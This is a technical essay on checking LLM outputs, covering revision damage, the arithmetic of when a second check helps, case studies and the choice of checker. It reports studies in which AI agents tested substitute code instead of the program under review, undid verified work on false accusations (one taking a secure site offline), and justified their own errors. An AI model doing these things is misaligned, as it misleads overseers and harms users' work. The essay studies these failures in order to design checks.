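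A check can detect a mismatch between a model's reasoning and its answer only after the model has answered. The check also needs access to the reasoning, which the final output usually leaves out.

### Private or copied text

A model can reproduce text from its training data or from documents the system gives it. In a support system, a reply might include another customer's address from a retrieved record. A pattern check can find a card number, and a comparison with the customer's own record can find an address that belongs to someone else. Finding copied passages requires a search of published work, and copied ideas are harder to find because the wording may be new.

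Feng and colleagues call reproducing known results without credit "subconscious plagiarism". Eight of their 13 meaningful solutions were to problems already solved in the literature. The agent itself pointed to the published solution for five of these. It produced its own solutions to the other three, and people later found earlier ones. The team searched the agent's reasoning on those three for signs of direct copying and found none, but could not rule out that the agent had absorbed the ideas in training. The answer to one of the three was a passing remark in a 1981 paper. Looking for earlier solutions and making sure that the agent had answered the intended question took the mathematicians longer than any other step.

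An earlier check can find some of these faults. Software can remove private records before the model sees them, and it can spot a card number as soon as the model writes one. Copying takes longer to recognize, because a few matching words may be a coincidence. Details in different parts of an answer, such as a job title in one paragraph and a small town in another, may also identify a person only when combined, and only a check of the whole text can find this problem.

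## Why approving the draft does not approve the final text

A checker that approves a draft has approved only that text. If the system then revises, translates, shortens or reformats the draft, or inserts a result from a tool, the user receives a text the checker never examined. Checking the draft is still worthwhile, but mainly for a reason other than approving the final text.

### What a draft check does well

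An early check can stop a wrong approach before the system does more work on it. Suppose the online shop's model drafts a returns notice in English, and the system then translates it into six languages. If the draft gives the wrong deadline, checking the English text prevents six faulty translations. A check at the end would find the same error in all six translations, and the system would have to redo them all.

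A draft can be correct when it is checked and still pick up errors before release. A translation may change "ten working days" to "ten days". Shortening the notice to fit a text message may remove the exception for sale items. A template can insert the wrong order number, and a tool can fill in an amount that wasn't in the draft.

Formatting alone can make a good answer fail. *Cross-Model LLM Code Review* (Xiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a case in which a model put code fences (the marks that set off code in a chat reply) around its program, and the testing software couldn't read it. The program passed once a reviewing model removed the fences.

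### An example with invented numbers

Suppose 200 of 1,000 drafts are faulty. The draft check catches 60% of the faulty drafts and wrongly flags 5% of the sound ones. Revision repairs 70% of the faulty drafts that the check caught and breaks 10% of the sound ones it flagged. Formatting then spoils 2% of the texts that are sound at that point. All these rates are invented. They leave about 138 faulty texts:

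| Why the final text is faulty | Calculation | Texts |
|---|---|---|
| The draft check missed the fault | 40% of 200 | 80 |
| Revision failed to repair a caught fault | 30% of 120 | 36 |
| Revision broke a sound draft | 10% of 40 | 4 |
| Formatting spoiled a sound text | 2% of 880 | about 18 |

The draft check reduced the number of faulty texts from about 216 to 138. But 58 of those 138 took their final form after the check ran, so it could not have covered their final versions. Even a draft check with no misses and no false alarms would leave about 79 faulty texts, including 60 that revision failed to repair and 19 that formatting made faulty.

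A second pass checks those 58 texts for the first time and rechecks the 80 that the draft check missed. If the second pass uses the same checker with the same instructions, it will probably miss many of the 80 again, so most of its benefit may come from the 58.

### Revision can break a sound answer

The example assumes that revision breaks one in ten of the sound drafts the checker wrongly flags. The best recent measurement for computer programs is higher. *Are LLMs Reliable Code Reviewers?* (Jin and Chen, 2026) found that language models often rejected correct programs, and did so more often when the instructions also asked for an explanation and a fix. *What Do Explanations and Fixes Add to LLM Code Review?* (Farrag, 2026) repeated the test in November 2026 with six newer models from six companies.

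Each model reviewed short Python and Java programs, 424 labelled correct and 612 labelled buggy. The false-alarm rate was 10.6% when Farrag asked only for a verdict and 16.0% when he also asked for an explanation and a fix. He then ran the fixes. Of 406 fixes to programs labelled correct, 50 failed the tests and 21 did not run, a breakage rate of 17.5%. Fixes to buggy programs passed the tests 93.1% of the time.

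However, Farrag compared the rejected programs with their written requirements and found that many of those labeled correct had real defects, so the models had been right to reject them. With corrected labels, the false-alarm rate was only 5.9%, but the breakage rate rose to 28.9% (35 of 121 fixes). The sample is small, and the 95% confidence interval runs from 14% to 44%.

Suppose a system reviewed 100 programs, ten of them buggy, and applied every fix automatically. At the corrected rates, the review would catch nearly all ten and repair about nine. It would also flag about five correct programs, and the fixes would break one or two of them. The number of faulty programs would fall from ten to about two, but nearly all of those remaining would be ones the system had changed after the verdict.

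Farrag also let OpenAI's coding agent run code while it reviewed 300 programs. The agent ran commands in 171 of the reviews. In 168 of those, it replaced the original program with its own fix and ran only the fix, so its test results came from a different program from the one it was judging.

Whether revision helps overall depends partly on which model wrote the answer and which one revises it. Xiang and colleagues gave 116 programming problems to Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 and had each model review the other's programs without running them. Claude fixed 26 of GPT-5.5's 33 failing programs and broke 5 of the 83 that passed. GPT-5.5 fixed 3 of Claude's 10 failing programs and broke 13 of the 106 that passed. The reviewer had to return a complete program every time, which may have encouraged unnecessary rewriting. In one case, GPT-5.5 replaced a working method with one that failed. Xiang and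 colleagues recommend skipping this kind of review when Claude writes the program.

Whether revision improves a draft also depends on what evidence the model has. *Reassessing One-Round Test-Time Refinement for Code Generation* (2026) compares two ways of revising the same drafts, across 21 combinations of model and test. Revision based on the model's own critique lowered accuracy in 16 combinations, while revision based on the results of running the program raised accuracy in 16 and lowered it in none.

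*Repairing LLM-Generated Specifications with Deterministic Diagnosis* (2026) reports a similar difference for formal specifications, which state a problem in a language that a program can process. Revision broke 11.8% of correct specifications when a language model diagnosed the faults, and broke more specifications than it fixed, compared with 1.3% of correct specifications broken when a deterministic program made the diagnosis. Wang-Lin, Isopoussu and Mahon (2026), in *If It's Not Buggy, Don't Fix It*, likewise found that models asked to fix bugs without such evidence damaged correct programs at a higher rate than they repaired buggy ones.

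A false alarm also acts as a false accusation, and models often give in to false accusations. *You're Right, Let Me Fix It* (Mao, Qian and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 365 tasks in which a message wrongly blamed an agent's correct work for some later problem. The agent could not settle the matter itself, so the right response was to leave the work alone and ask for evidence. In one task, the message blamed a website's security certificate. GPT-5.6 Sol recognized that there was no replacement but removed the certificate anyway, which took the secure site offline.

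The agent damaged its work in 12.5% of runs with Claude Sonnet 5, the lowest rate, and 60% with MiniMax-M2.7, the highest. On average, the damage was only slightly less severe when the agent had just built and verified the work itself. Mao and colleagues designed these tasks to mislead, so a checker's ordinary false alarms may do less harm. Requiring the agent to present new evidence that it could check before undoing verified work cut the share of damaged runs from 42% to 13% across two of the models.

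### Later edits can damage an approved document

The invented example also assumes that formatting spoils 2% of sound texts. That may be about right for a simple template, but larger edits by a language model can do much more damage. *LLMs Corrupt Your Documents When You Delegate* (Laban, Schnabel and Neville, 2026) measured such damage for 19 models and 52 kinds of document, including accounting ledgers, recipes, subtitles and sheet music.

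The experiment used edits that can be undone. For example, a model first splits a ledger into a separate file for each type of expense. In a new session, it then merges the files back into one ledger in date order. A perfect editor would recover the original, so any difference from it is damage. Each run had ten such pairs, or 20 edits, and the model also received related documents that it didn't need.

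For each kind of document, a program extracted the content and scored its similarity to the original. Writing 200 grams of butter as 0.2 kilograms cost nothing, but changing 200 grams to 800 lowered the score sharply. Laban and colleagues called a drop of at least ten points in one pair of edits a critical failure. These are the results for the three best models:

| | Similarity after 2 edits | Similarity after 20 edits | Runs with a critical failure within 2 edits | Runs with a critical failure within 20 edits |
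|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 96.8% | 80.9% | 6.5% | 38.1% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 73.1% | 13.7% | 49.7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 94.3% | 71.5% | 13.9% | 55.2% |

The best-known result is that these models lost about 25% of a document's content after 20 edits. Few approved answers go through 20 edits before release, so the figures after two edits are more relevant to a second check. With Claude Opus 4.6 or GPT-5.4, about one document in seven had a critical failure within two edits.

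Critical failures accounted for about 80% of all the damage. Only a few edits did great harm, so inspecting a small sample of outputs could easily miss them. Weaker models mostly deleted content, but the leading models mostly kept it and introduced errors, which counting rows or ingredients won't reveal. A language model was not a good substitute for the specialized scoring programs either. When GPT-5.4 judged how similar two versions were, its scores explained at most a quarter of the variation in the programs' scores.

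These figures probably overstate the risk for a short customer email. The documents were several pages long, and many of the edits reorganized the whole text, which caused more damage than local changes. In Python code, 17 of the 19 models preserved essentially everything. The models also date from early 2026 or earlier, and models have been improving quickly. The score after 20 edits rose from 14.7% to 71.5% in the 16 months between the versions of GPT-4o and GPT-5.4 that Laban and colleagues tested.

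### Telling a harmful revision from a useful one

A system could avoid some of this damage by keeping useful revisions and blocking harmful ones. Hu (2026) argues in *One Axis, No Brake* that this is as hard as knowing whether the first answer was right.

The argument is short. Consider only the cases in which the model changed its answer. Let c be 1 if the first answer was right and 0 if it was wrong. Let V be 0 if the revision was harmful, meaning that it abandoned a right answer, and 1 if it was useful, meaning that it abandoned a wrong one. Then

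V = 1 − c

so any score that separates harmful revisions from useful ones also separates right first answers from wrong ones, and equally well. (This definition is generous to revision, because it counts a change from one wrong answer to another as useful.)

Hu tested how well models can do this. He had open models answer multiple-choice questions, told them that a panel of other models disagreed, and let them answer again. He then used the models' stated confidence, the probabilities they assigned to their answers, and their internal activations to estimate whether each first answer was right. On the measure Kale used, where guessing scores 50%, the best signals scored between 64% and 89%, depending on the model and the test.

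That is well above chance but not good enough for a reliable filter. A filter set to catch about 95% of the harmful revisions also blocked most of the useful ones. Combining several signals did not help on average. One model's written reasons for its revisions were no help, because a classifier trained on them scored 46%.

Most of Hu's models were small and now look old, and the panel gave no arguments for its answer. A current model that receives a specific objection may well do better. But the equation holds for any model, so Hu recommends adding an outside verifier or retrieved evidence.

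### Why the same check is worth running again

A final check can be useful even if it only repeats a check the system has already run many times. The Ax-Prover system writes mathematical proofs in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step. It divides the work among three agents (Breen, Del Tredici and colleagues, *Ax-Prover*, 2026). The Prover writes the proof, the Verifier examines the result, and the Orchestrator passes messages between them and decides when to stop.

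The Prover first sketches the argument in ordinary language. It then writes each step in Lean with the placeholder "sorry", which stands for a missing proof, and replaces the placeholders one at a time. After each step it runs a Lean tool that reports errors. Draft checking works well here because the Prover can fix a mistake before later steps depend on it. On 100 hard problems, the Prover ran this tool about 31 times per problem.

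The Verifier runs the same tool on the finished file and accepts the proof only if there are no errors and no placeholders. The placeholder test is necessary because Lean gives a warning, not an error, for a proof that still contains "sorry".

Breen and colleagues give two reasons for having the Verifier, which they acknowledge may look redundant. The Prover sometimes stops while errors remain. It can also run out of steps and return whatever it has, since most of the experiments limited each attempt to 200 model calls and 25 minutes. Even if the Prover's earlier checks were all accurate, they applied to earlier versions of the file.

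Ax-Prover produced a valid proof for only 26 of those 100 hard problems. Some of the other 74 were impossible because the problem itself contained a mistake. Still, about 31 checks per problem did not guarantee that the finished file contained a proof.

The same thing can happen with the shop's refund email. Suppose a checker finds the wrong refund period and the model starts to correct it, but the system reaches its time limit before the revision is complete. The email is still wrong, and comparing it with the policy again just before release would catch the error.

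### When one check is enough

If nothing changes after the draft check, the draft is the final output and one check is enough. A program can confirm this by comparing the approved draft with the final output character by character. It should use the text that leaves the system, since an email template or a cache may have altered it.

A single check is also enough when the final check takes little compute and little work is lost by discarding a bad answer. The shop's model can write a refund email in seconds, so the system could check only the finished email and write another if it fails. A draft check is worth adding when the later steps take a lot of time or compute, as with the six translations, or when they can't be undone.

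If the approved draft is only placed in a template, the second check can be narrow. A program can confirm that the approved paragraphs are unchanged, compare the inserted name and order number with the customer's record, and check the whole text against limits such as maximum length. A translation or summary needs a fuller check because the meaning of any sentence may have changed.

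## When a second check raises accuracy: the arithmetic and a measured case

Checking and then revising answers corrects some wrong ones and damages some right ones. Whether overall accuracy rises depends on four rates and on how accurate the answers were to begin with.

### The formula

Let p be the share of answers that are sound before the check, c the catch rate and f the false-alarm rate. Revision repairs a share r of the faulty answers it receives (the fix rate) and damages a share b of the sound ones (the breakage rate).

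Of the sound answers, a share fb ends up damaged, which leaves p(1 − fb). Faulty answers make up 1 − p of the total, and a share cr of them ends up repaired, which adds (1 − p)cr. Accuracy after one check and one revision is therefore

p′ = p(1 − fb) + (1 − p)cr

as Dastidar (2026) writes it in *Where Does Agent Reliability Come From?* The check raises accuracy only if

(1 − p)cr > pfb

The formula always holds for answers that someone has already counted, because it only restates the counts. Using it to predict results on new answers assumes that the rates will stay the same.

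In an invented example, the online shop's checker flags 50% of faulty replies and 10% of sound ones. Revision repairs 80% of the faulty replies it receives and damages 25% of the sound ones, so cr is 40% and fb is 2.5%. The shop applies this check to 1,000 replies from each of two models:

| | Weaker model | Stronger model |
|---|---|---|
| Sound before the check | 800 | 960 |
| Faulty replies repaired | 80 | 16 |
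| Sound replies damaged | 20 | 24 |
| Sound after the check | 860 | 952 |

The check helps the weaker model and harms the stronger one, even though the four rates are the same for both, because the stronger model gives it fewer wrong answers to correct and more right ones to spoil. At these rates, the check stops helping once the model's accuracy before the check passes cr/(cr + fb), which is about 94%.

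Dividing both sides of the condition by (1 − p)fb shows that the ratio of cr to fb has to exceed p/(1 − p). This threshold rises quickly with accuracy, from 3 at 75% to 19 at 95%, as Reitich (2026) points out in *Correction and Corruption*. At 95% accuracy, a check that makes more than one in 19 correct answers wrong lowers accuracy, even if it repairs every wrong answer.

This is part of the reason GPT-4 did worse after reconsidering its answers to school mathematics problems in the 2023 experiment described earlier. Reitich went back to the counts, which showed 191 right answers out of 200 before the first round of revision and 183 after it. Only nine answers were wrong at the start, so GPT-4 must have changed between 8 and 17 right answers to wrong ones, depending on how many of the nine it fixed.

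A stronger model may also correct a smaller share of its own mistakes, perhaps because the ones it still makes are harder. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (2026) compared three models that are now old. The most accurate, a DeepSeek model that was right 94% of the time, corrected 16.7% of its errors, while the other two corrected 26.8% and 29.1%. The DeepSeek figure is based on a small number of errors.

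### A check that helps and a check that harms

AI agents that work by typing commands into a computer usually test their own work before finishing. In *Can Terminal Agents Trust Their Own Verification?*, Luo, Wei and colleagues (2026) followed ten such agents through 89 tasks. They recreated the state of the computer when each agent first had a complete solution and ran the official test on it, so they could compare the agent's verdict on its solution with the test result.

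On average, 31.9% of the first solutions were right. The agents' checks caught 61.4% of the wrong ones, and the agents repaired 49.4% of those they caught. The gain is

(1 − p)cr = 0.681 × 0.614 × 0.494 = 0.206

or about 21 percentage points. The checks passed 90.25% of the right solutions, so false alarms affected at most 9.75% of them. Even if every false alarm had ruined a solution, the loss would have been only three points. The measured accuracy at the end was 57.3%, higher than the formula predicts, probably because the agents could keep testing and revising after the first check.

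The same kind of check can do harm when revision loses correct facts at nearly the rate it recovers missing or wrong ones. In *When Self-Verification Hurts*, Guo, Liang and colleagues (2026) had three open models answer questions about company finances, then gave each a general instruction to check its answer against the evidence and revise it. They listed the facts a complete answer to each question had to state correctly. Revision recovered 8.1% of the facts that the first answers had missed or got wrong, and lost 6.7% of those they had got right.

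When cr is 0.081 and fb is 0.067, the check helps only if p is below 0.081/(0.081 + 0.067), or 55%. On FinQA, a set of questions that require calculation, the three models started at 63% to 70% accuracy and all got worse. On two harder sets, where they started at 6% to 31%, five of the six scores rose. All nine changes were under one percentage point, which is a single question on the smallest set, so the pattern is only suggestive.

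Guo and colleagues then limited when the models could revise and what they could change. A preliminary check estimated how much of the answer was wrong, and the model revised the answer only if the estimate was above the break-even point. The model was given something specific to check and could make only a narrow edit. This procedure recovered 14.6% of the missing facts and lost 2.1% of the correct ones. FinQA scores rose about three to four points above those of the first answers.

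Low initial accuracy doesn't guarantee a gain. On questions about medical images, *Verification Mirage* (2026) reports that five rounds of feedback from a model's own checks lowered average accuracy from 41.2% to 38.6%. For accuracy to fall from 41.2%, the model must have spoiled a share of its right answers at least 1.4 times as large as the share of its wrong answers that it repaired.

When many answers are wrong, a higher catch rate can raise accuracy much more than a lower false-alarm rate. *BiVerify* (2026) compares ways of checking mathematics answers, starting from the same 543 right and 647 wrong answers. The new method repaired 261 wrong answers and spoiled 22 right ones, while an older method repaired 61 and spoiled 20. Accuracy rose from 46% to 66% with the new method and to 49% with the older one.

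A system can also discard a flagged answer and generate another from scratch. A false alarm then costs another attempt but can't damage anything, so b drops out. If the new attempts are as good on average as the first, and the system continues until one passes, the accuracy of the released answers is

p(1 − f) / [p(1 − f) + (1 − p)(1 − c)]

Checking raises the accuracy of released answers whenever the checker flags faulty answers more often than sound ones. Watts and Sokol, in *A Voter-Based Stochastic Rejection-Method Framework for Asymptotically Safe Language Model Outputs* (2026), tested this with GPT-3.5, a long-obsolete model, as a customer service chatbot that had to keep a password secret. Without checks, 22% of replies to a hostile message revealed the password. When at least four of six checkers had to approve each reply, 3.2% did.

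### How Leni checks a spreadsheet

Leni sells an AI business analyst, and Dastidar is its founder and chief executive. Leni's July 2026 study therefore evaluates the company's own product, and nobody has independently replicated it. The study is still unusually useful because it includes enough counts to estimate the catch, fix and false-alarm rates for one working system.

The test was SpreadsheetBench Verified, a public set of 400 spreadsheet tasks. A task counts as passed only if every cell in the answer area matches a reference file. Leni's system handles each one in five steps:

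1. Edit: Claude Opus 4.6 changes the workbook and saves it.
2. Recalculate: a server opens the file in LibreOffice, a free office program, and recalculates every formula.
3. Read back: a separate routine reads the resulting values.
4. Compare: a small model that Leni trained for this job, called Leni-Cell-S, compares the values with the user's instructions and flags any discrepancy.
5. Correct: if there is a flag, Claude makes a targeted fix and Leni-Cell-S checks again.

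The system allows two rounds of this and then recalculates the workbook a last time.

Claude cannot see many of the faults while it is editing, because the software library it uses writes formulas into cells without calculating them. A formula that adds up a column can look right but leave out figures stored as text, and Claude doesn't see the total. Spreadsheet programs can also give different results for the same formula. Recalculation therefore gives the checker information that did not exist when Claude wrote the formula. In the six tasks that the check rescued, the faults were mainly formulas that gave unexpected results, outdated stored values, and formats that turned out wrong after recalculation.

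### The results in the formula

The check ran on 397 of the 400 tasks:

| | Sound workbook | Faulty workbook |
|---|---|---|
| Leni-Cell-S confirmed it | 357 | 32 |
| Leni-Cell-S flagged it | 0 | 8 (6 repaired, 2 not) |

So p is 357/397, or 89.9%. The catch rate is 8/40, or 20%, the fix rate is 6/8, or 75%, and the false-alarm rate is zero. With no false alarms there is no breakage to measure, and the formula gives

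p′ = 0.899 + 0.101 × 0.20 × 0.75 = 0.914

which is 363 of the 397 tasks. The match with the real result is no evidence for the formula, because the rates come from the same tasks. Two of the three tasks that the check didn't cover also passed, for a final score of 365 out of 400, or 91.25%.

With only 40 faulty workbooks, the 95% confidence interval for the catch rate runs from about 10% to 35%. The check raised no false alarms among 357 sound workbooks, which is compatible with a true false-alarm rate of up to about 1%. At that rate, if every false alarm ruined a workbook, false alarms would lower accuracy by 0.9 points, but the check would still raise it overall.

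The count of zero false alarms is in some doubt. Dastidar also reports that 26 tasks went into a second round after the system changed its output in the first, and that 22 of them passed. He does not explain why 26 outputs changed if Leni-Cell-S flagged only eight. Some of the others may have been harmless false alarms. In the abstract, Dastidar claims only that no false alarm turned a pass into a failure, which is enough for the accuracy calculation.

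Dastidar estimates that a better catch rate could raise accuracy by up to eight points, and a better fix rate by at most half a point. Gaining all eight points would require the system to repair all 32 of the faults it now misses. At the measured fix rate it would repair 24 of them, a gain of six points, so improving the catch rate would still help more than improving the fix rate.

### How much of the gain came from the check

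Leni's headline result is a gain of 11 points over Claude Opus 4.6 alone. Most of it did not come from the recalculation check:

| | Tasks passed | Accuracy | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 alone | 321 | 80.25% | |
| With Leni's instructions and surrounding software | 359 | 89.75% | 9.5 points |
| With the recalculation check as well | 365 | 91.25% | 1.5 points |

The first row comes from the test's public leaderboard, where the model had a three-line prompt, and Leni did not rerun it. The second row already includes some checking, because Leni instructs Claude to validate its own work. The outside check therefore added the 1.5 points to a system that was already checking itself.

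They are also fewer than the roughly three points that Dastidar treats as the smallest reliable difference between runs. Server failures disrupted an earlier run of the same system, which scored 356. The six repairs did happen in the reported run, but another run might have produced three or ten.

A small gain can matter more in a long task. If ten steps must all succeed and each succeeds 95% of the time, the whole task succeeds 60% of the time. Checking every step at Leni's rates would raise each step's success rate to 95.75% and the whole task's to 65%. The study doesn't confirm this prediction, since Leni's checking added only about one point on GAIA, a test of longer tasks that use many tools. The starting figure for that comparison was an internal estimate.

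### Giving the comparison back to Claude

Leni also had Claude, which had written the workbook, do the comparison in place of Leni-Cell-S, and the number of rescued tasks fell from six to two. In a separate test with questions based on made-up premises, a similar swap lowered the share of correct rejections by four to five percentage points.

According to Dastidar, Claude tended to justify the cells it had just written instead of flagging them. If so, recalculated values are not enough, because the checker also has to act on them.

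This is weak evidence, though. Each swap was a single internal run, and a difference of four tasks out of 400 could easily be chance. The swap also changed two things at once: Leni-Cell-S had not written the workbook, and Leni had trained it specifically to compare cells. Leni did not try a general model from another company, which would have helped show whether independence or training made the difference.

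### What a confirmed answer is worth

Leni-Cell-S confirmed 389 workbooks, of which 32 were wrong. A confirmed workbook was therefore right 91.8% of the time, compared with 89.9% for all the workbooks before the check, a gain of less than two percentage points. A flag was much more informative, since all eight flagged workbooks were wrong.

Most of the reliability of a confirmed workbook came from Claude's work before the check. In Luo, Wei and colleagues' study, the agents' own checks caught three times the share of faults that Leni's did, yet only 51.5% of the solutions that passed were right, because so few were right to begin with. An answer that passes a check can therefore be much less likely to be right in one system than in another, even if the first system's checks catch a larger share of faults.

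Leni has not yet worked out why its check missed the 32 faults. Leni-Cell-S may have overlooked discrepancies visible in the recalculated values, or LibreOffice may have calculated something differently from the reference file. Claude may also have misunderstood the task, and recalculating a formula can't show whether it is the one the user wanted.

The formula for released answers also gives the accuracy of confirmed ones, and it shows that the check is far from a guarantee. For 99% of confirmed workbooks to be right, with the same model writing them and still no false alarms, Leni-Cell-S would have to catch about 91% of the faulty workbooks instead of 20%.

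## Who or what should do the second check

The choice of checker matters mainly because a checker that makes the same mistakes as the writer will approve them. The options are the same model in the same session, the same model in a fresh context, a different model, a small model trained for the job, and a deterministic check. When Leni had Claude check spreadsheets that Claude had written, this led to fewer corrected spreadsheets than a check by Leni's own specialist model, but the test was too small to show why.

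### The same model, in the same session or a new one

A model that checks its answer in the same session still has the request, the documents and its own reasoning. No other checker gets as much information, but it includes whatever misled the model. If the shop's model noted early on that refunds take "ten days", its check starts from that note, so it can't easily judge whether it read the policy correctly.

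Models can miss their own errors even when they are able to fix them. *Limits of Self-Correction in LLMs* (Brilliant, 2026) cites an experiment by Tsui in which 14 models failed to correct 64.5% of their own errors on average, although they could correct identical errors in outside text.

A checker that starts in a fresh context doesn't see the earlier reasoning, so it isn't biased toward justifying it. The operator decides whether the checker receives only the output or also the request and the policy. Without the request, it can't judge whether the output answers the question. The checker also has the same training as the writer, so any false belief from training remains. Panickssery and colleagues found in 2024 that models tend to favor their own writing, and a new session may not remove this preference because the text hasn't changed. Brilliant recommends a fresh context as a practical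 starting point but says that its benefit still needs testing.

### Song's comparison of ten reviewers

A different model should repeat fewer of the writer's mistakes. Song (2026), in *When Does a Second Model Help?*, compared this option with the first two. (This is Song Tae-Eun, not the Song whose team defined the generation-verification gap.)

Claude Opus 4.6 wrote 30 artifacts in Korean: ten pieces of Python code, ten technical tutorials and ten presentation scripts. It then planted 150 errors, five in each artifact, including wrong facts, contradictions and missing functions. Song had Claude and three other models look for errors under ten conditions. Each condition covered every artifact three times, for a total of 900 sessions.

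A program matched the reported errors with the planted ones. Precision is the share of reported errors that match a planted one, and recall is the share of planted errors that the reviewer found. F1 combines them and is high only if both are high:

F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

Song calculated F1 for each session and then averaged, so the F1 column below doesn't follow exactly from the other two.

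| Reviewer | What it received | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | Request and artifact | 32.3% | 28.6% | 38.4% |
| GPT-5.4 | Artifact only | 32.1% | 27.5% | 39.8% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Artifact only | 29.0% | 29.2% | 29.3% |
| Claude, new session | Artifact only | 28.6% | 31.5% | 27.1% |
| Claude, same session | Whole conversation | 27.1% | 26.2% | 28.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Artifact only | 27.0% | 34.2% | 23.9% |
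| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Request and artifact | 26.8% | 30.6% | 24.9% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | Request and artifact | 24.0% | 35.1% | 20.0% |
| Claude, new session as a sub-agent | Request and artifact | 23.8% | 27.4% | 21.8% |
| Claude, second review in the same session | Whole conversation | 21.7% | 21.0% | 22.7% |

The scores are low partly because a reviewer lost precision when it found a genuine error that Claude had made by accident. Only the last row differs significantly from the result for Claude in a new session with only the artifact. In the last row, Claude had already reviewed the artifact once and was told to look for what it had missed. GPT-5.4's lead and the 1.5 points that Claude gained from a new session could both be due to chance.

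The best reviewer may depend on the material. On code, Claude in a new session had the highest F1, 40.7%, against 37.2% for GPT-5.4 with the request. On the tutorials, all six conditions with another model scored higher than all four with Claude. GPT-5.4 with the request scored 42.1% there, against 24.5% for Claude in a new session. Song did not test these differences for significance.

A different model also has its own gaps in knowledge. Song attributed 187 of the other models' 1,995 false findings to such gaps. In 136 of those, the reviewer reported that a tool or feature familiar to Claude did not exist.

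### What two reviews found together

Reviewers with similar scores can find different errors. In the first run, Claude in a new session found 56 planted errors, and GPT-5.4, given only the artifact, found 64. Together they found 85 different errors, and both found 35 of them (41.2%).

The mixed pair therefore covered 85 of 150 errors, or 56.7%. Two reviews by Claude in new sessions covered 64, or 42.7%. The 95% confidence interval for the 14-point difference runs from about 7 to 22 points. Both figures are at the top of their ranges across combinations of runs, which were 45% to 57% for the mixed pair and 30% to 43% for two Claude reviews. Adding Gemini 2.5 Pro as a third reviewer raised coverage only to 58.0%.

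The gain may have come from GPT-5.4 being a better reviewer rather than from using a different model. On the 29 artifacts with complete results, two GPT-5.4 reviews covered 52.4% of the errors and the mixed pair covered 56.6%, a difference that could be due to chance. To separate the two explanations, several models would have to write artifacts and review one another's, but Claude wrote all the artifacts here.

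The records of Claude's reviews are also weaker than those of the other models' reviews. Each of the 540 sessions with other models has a timestamp and names the model Song requested. For the 360 Claude sessions, the software running them copied the findings into files without keeping the raw output. Song excluded one run of 30 sessions because 92% of its findings appeared word for word in the script that wrote the files. He also excluded 14 failed sessions with other models.

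Language may have affected the comparison too. In the first run, 20 of Claude's 30 new-session reviews were in English, but the matching program compared keywords with Korean text. The program may therefore have missed some errors that Claude found, which would exaggerate the benefit of adding GPT-5.4. When Song repeated the comparison on published results from an older test, the mixed pair caught only 0.5 points more of the faulty responses, a difference that could be due to chance.

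I would still choose a different, capable model over a second review by the writer, at least for documents, but Song's experiment supports that only modestly.

### When two checkers make the same mistakes

Suppose two checkers each miss 20 of every 100 faulty refund emails, and the shop holds back any email that either one flags. If their misses are independent, both miss 20% of 20%, or four emails. If their misses are correlated, the chance that both miss the same faulty email is

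m² + ρm(1 − m)

where m is each checker's miss rate and ρ is the correlation, which is 0 if the misses are independent and 1 if they always coincide.

| Correlation | Faulty emails that both miss, out of 100 |
|---|---|
| 0 | 4 |
| 0.34 | about 9 |
| 0.53 | about 12 |
| 1 | 20 |

The two middle correlations come from *SynthAVE* (2026), which used 21 language-model judges to check labels for online shopping data. The average correlation between judges' errors was 0.34 for judges from different model families and 0.53 for judges from the same family. These figures cover all wrong verdicts, not just misses, so the table is only an illustration. A second checker also adds false alarms. If each checker independently flags 2% of sound emails by mistake, the shop will hold back almost 4% of them.

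Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the problem in nine models from seven developers. The models had to decide whether one sentence followed from another, contradicted it or did neither, and the correct answer was the one that most of 100 people had chosen. The average correlation between the models' errors was 0.391. A standard formula converts this into an equivalent number of independent judges:

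k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ) = 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391) = 2.18

where k is the number of judges and ρ is now the average correlation. At this correlation, even an unlimited number of judges would be worth only about 2.6 independent ones.

All nine models were wrong on 51 of the 1,000 items, when fewer than one such item would be expected if their errors were independent. When all nine agreed, they were right 90.9% of the time. The panel's majority vote was right 72.0% of the time and the best single model 71.8%, and on two similar tests the best single model beat the panel. But Kohli deliberately included many items on which people disagreed, so some of the shared errors may be reasonable readings of those items. The *SynthAVE* panel, however, beat each of its 21 judges, even though together they were equivalent to only about 2.6 independent ones.

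Brilliant gives a theoretical limit for a model that checks itself. Let G be the answer, T whether it is right, S the checker's score and Z the weaknesses that the writer and checker share. If the score carries information about correctness only through those weaknesses, then

I(T; S | G) ≤ I(T; Z | G)

where I is the amount that one quantity reveals about another once the answer is known. Repeated self-checks face a similar limit, so ten approvals may raise confidence without adding much evidence. The limit says little unless someone can identify the shared weaknesses independently, and Brilliant does not measure it for a real system. It also does not apply to a checker with its own access to the truth, such as a program that runs tests.

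### Proposing errors and validating them separately

Telling a model to be stricter can make it reject more sound answers. OSVerify, which Nie, Ye and colleagues (2026) describe in *One-Sided Verification Under Limited Expert Review*, tries to avoid this by separating the search for errors from the judgment of them. It checks mathematical proofs in three steps:

1. A proposer examines the whole solution, then its two halves, then up to four smaller parts. For each, it lists possible errors, with the complete solution still available.
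2. A validator takes one proposed error at a time and decides whether it is imaginary, minor or serious enough to invalidate the solution. It does this 16 times.
3. The system rejects the solution if the share of "serious" verdicts for any one proposed error reaches a set threshold.

The proposer can therefore be overly suspicious without every mistaken suspicion causing a false alarm. The design relies on a specific suspected error being easier to judge than a whole solution. On research-level proofs, the same open model, gpt-oss-120b, scored 90% at judging proposed errors and 68% at judging whole solutions, where guessing scores 50%.

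Nie and colleagues compared OSVerify with a vote among 16 general checks by the same model. These are the catch rates when the false-alarm rate could be at most 5%:

| | Putnam100 (competition proofs) | Hard2Verify (competition proofs) | FirstProof-Eval (research proofs) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vote among 16 checks | 38.4% | 69.2% | 35.9% |
| OSVerify | 70.4% | 84.7% | 58.0% |

OSVerify was also better on the research proofs when both methods used the same number of tokens. But the researchers chose the thresholds using the test answers. Each test also had only 35 to 50 valid solutions, so the 5% limit allowed one or two false alarms. The rates on new proofs could be noticeably worse.

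A higher catch rate saves experts a lot of reading when few solutions are valid. With p for the share that are sound, c for the catch rate and f for the false-alarm rate, the number of solutions an expert must read for each valid one is

1 + (1 − p)(1 − c) / [p(1 − f)]

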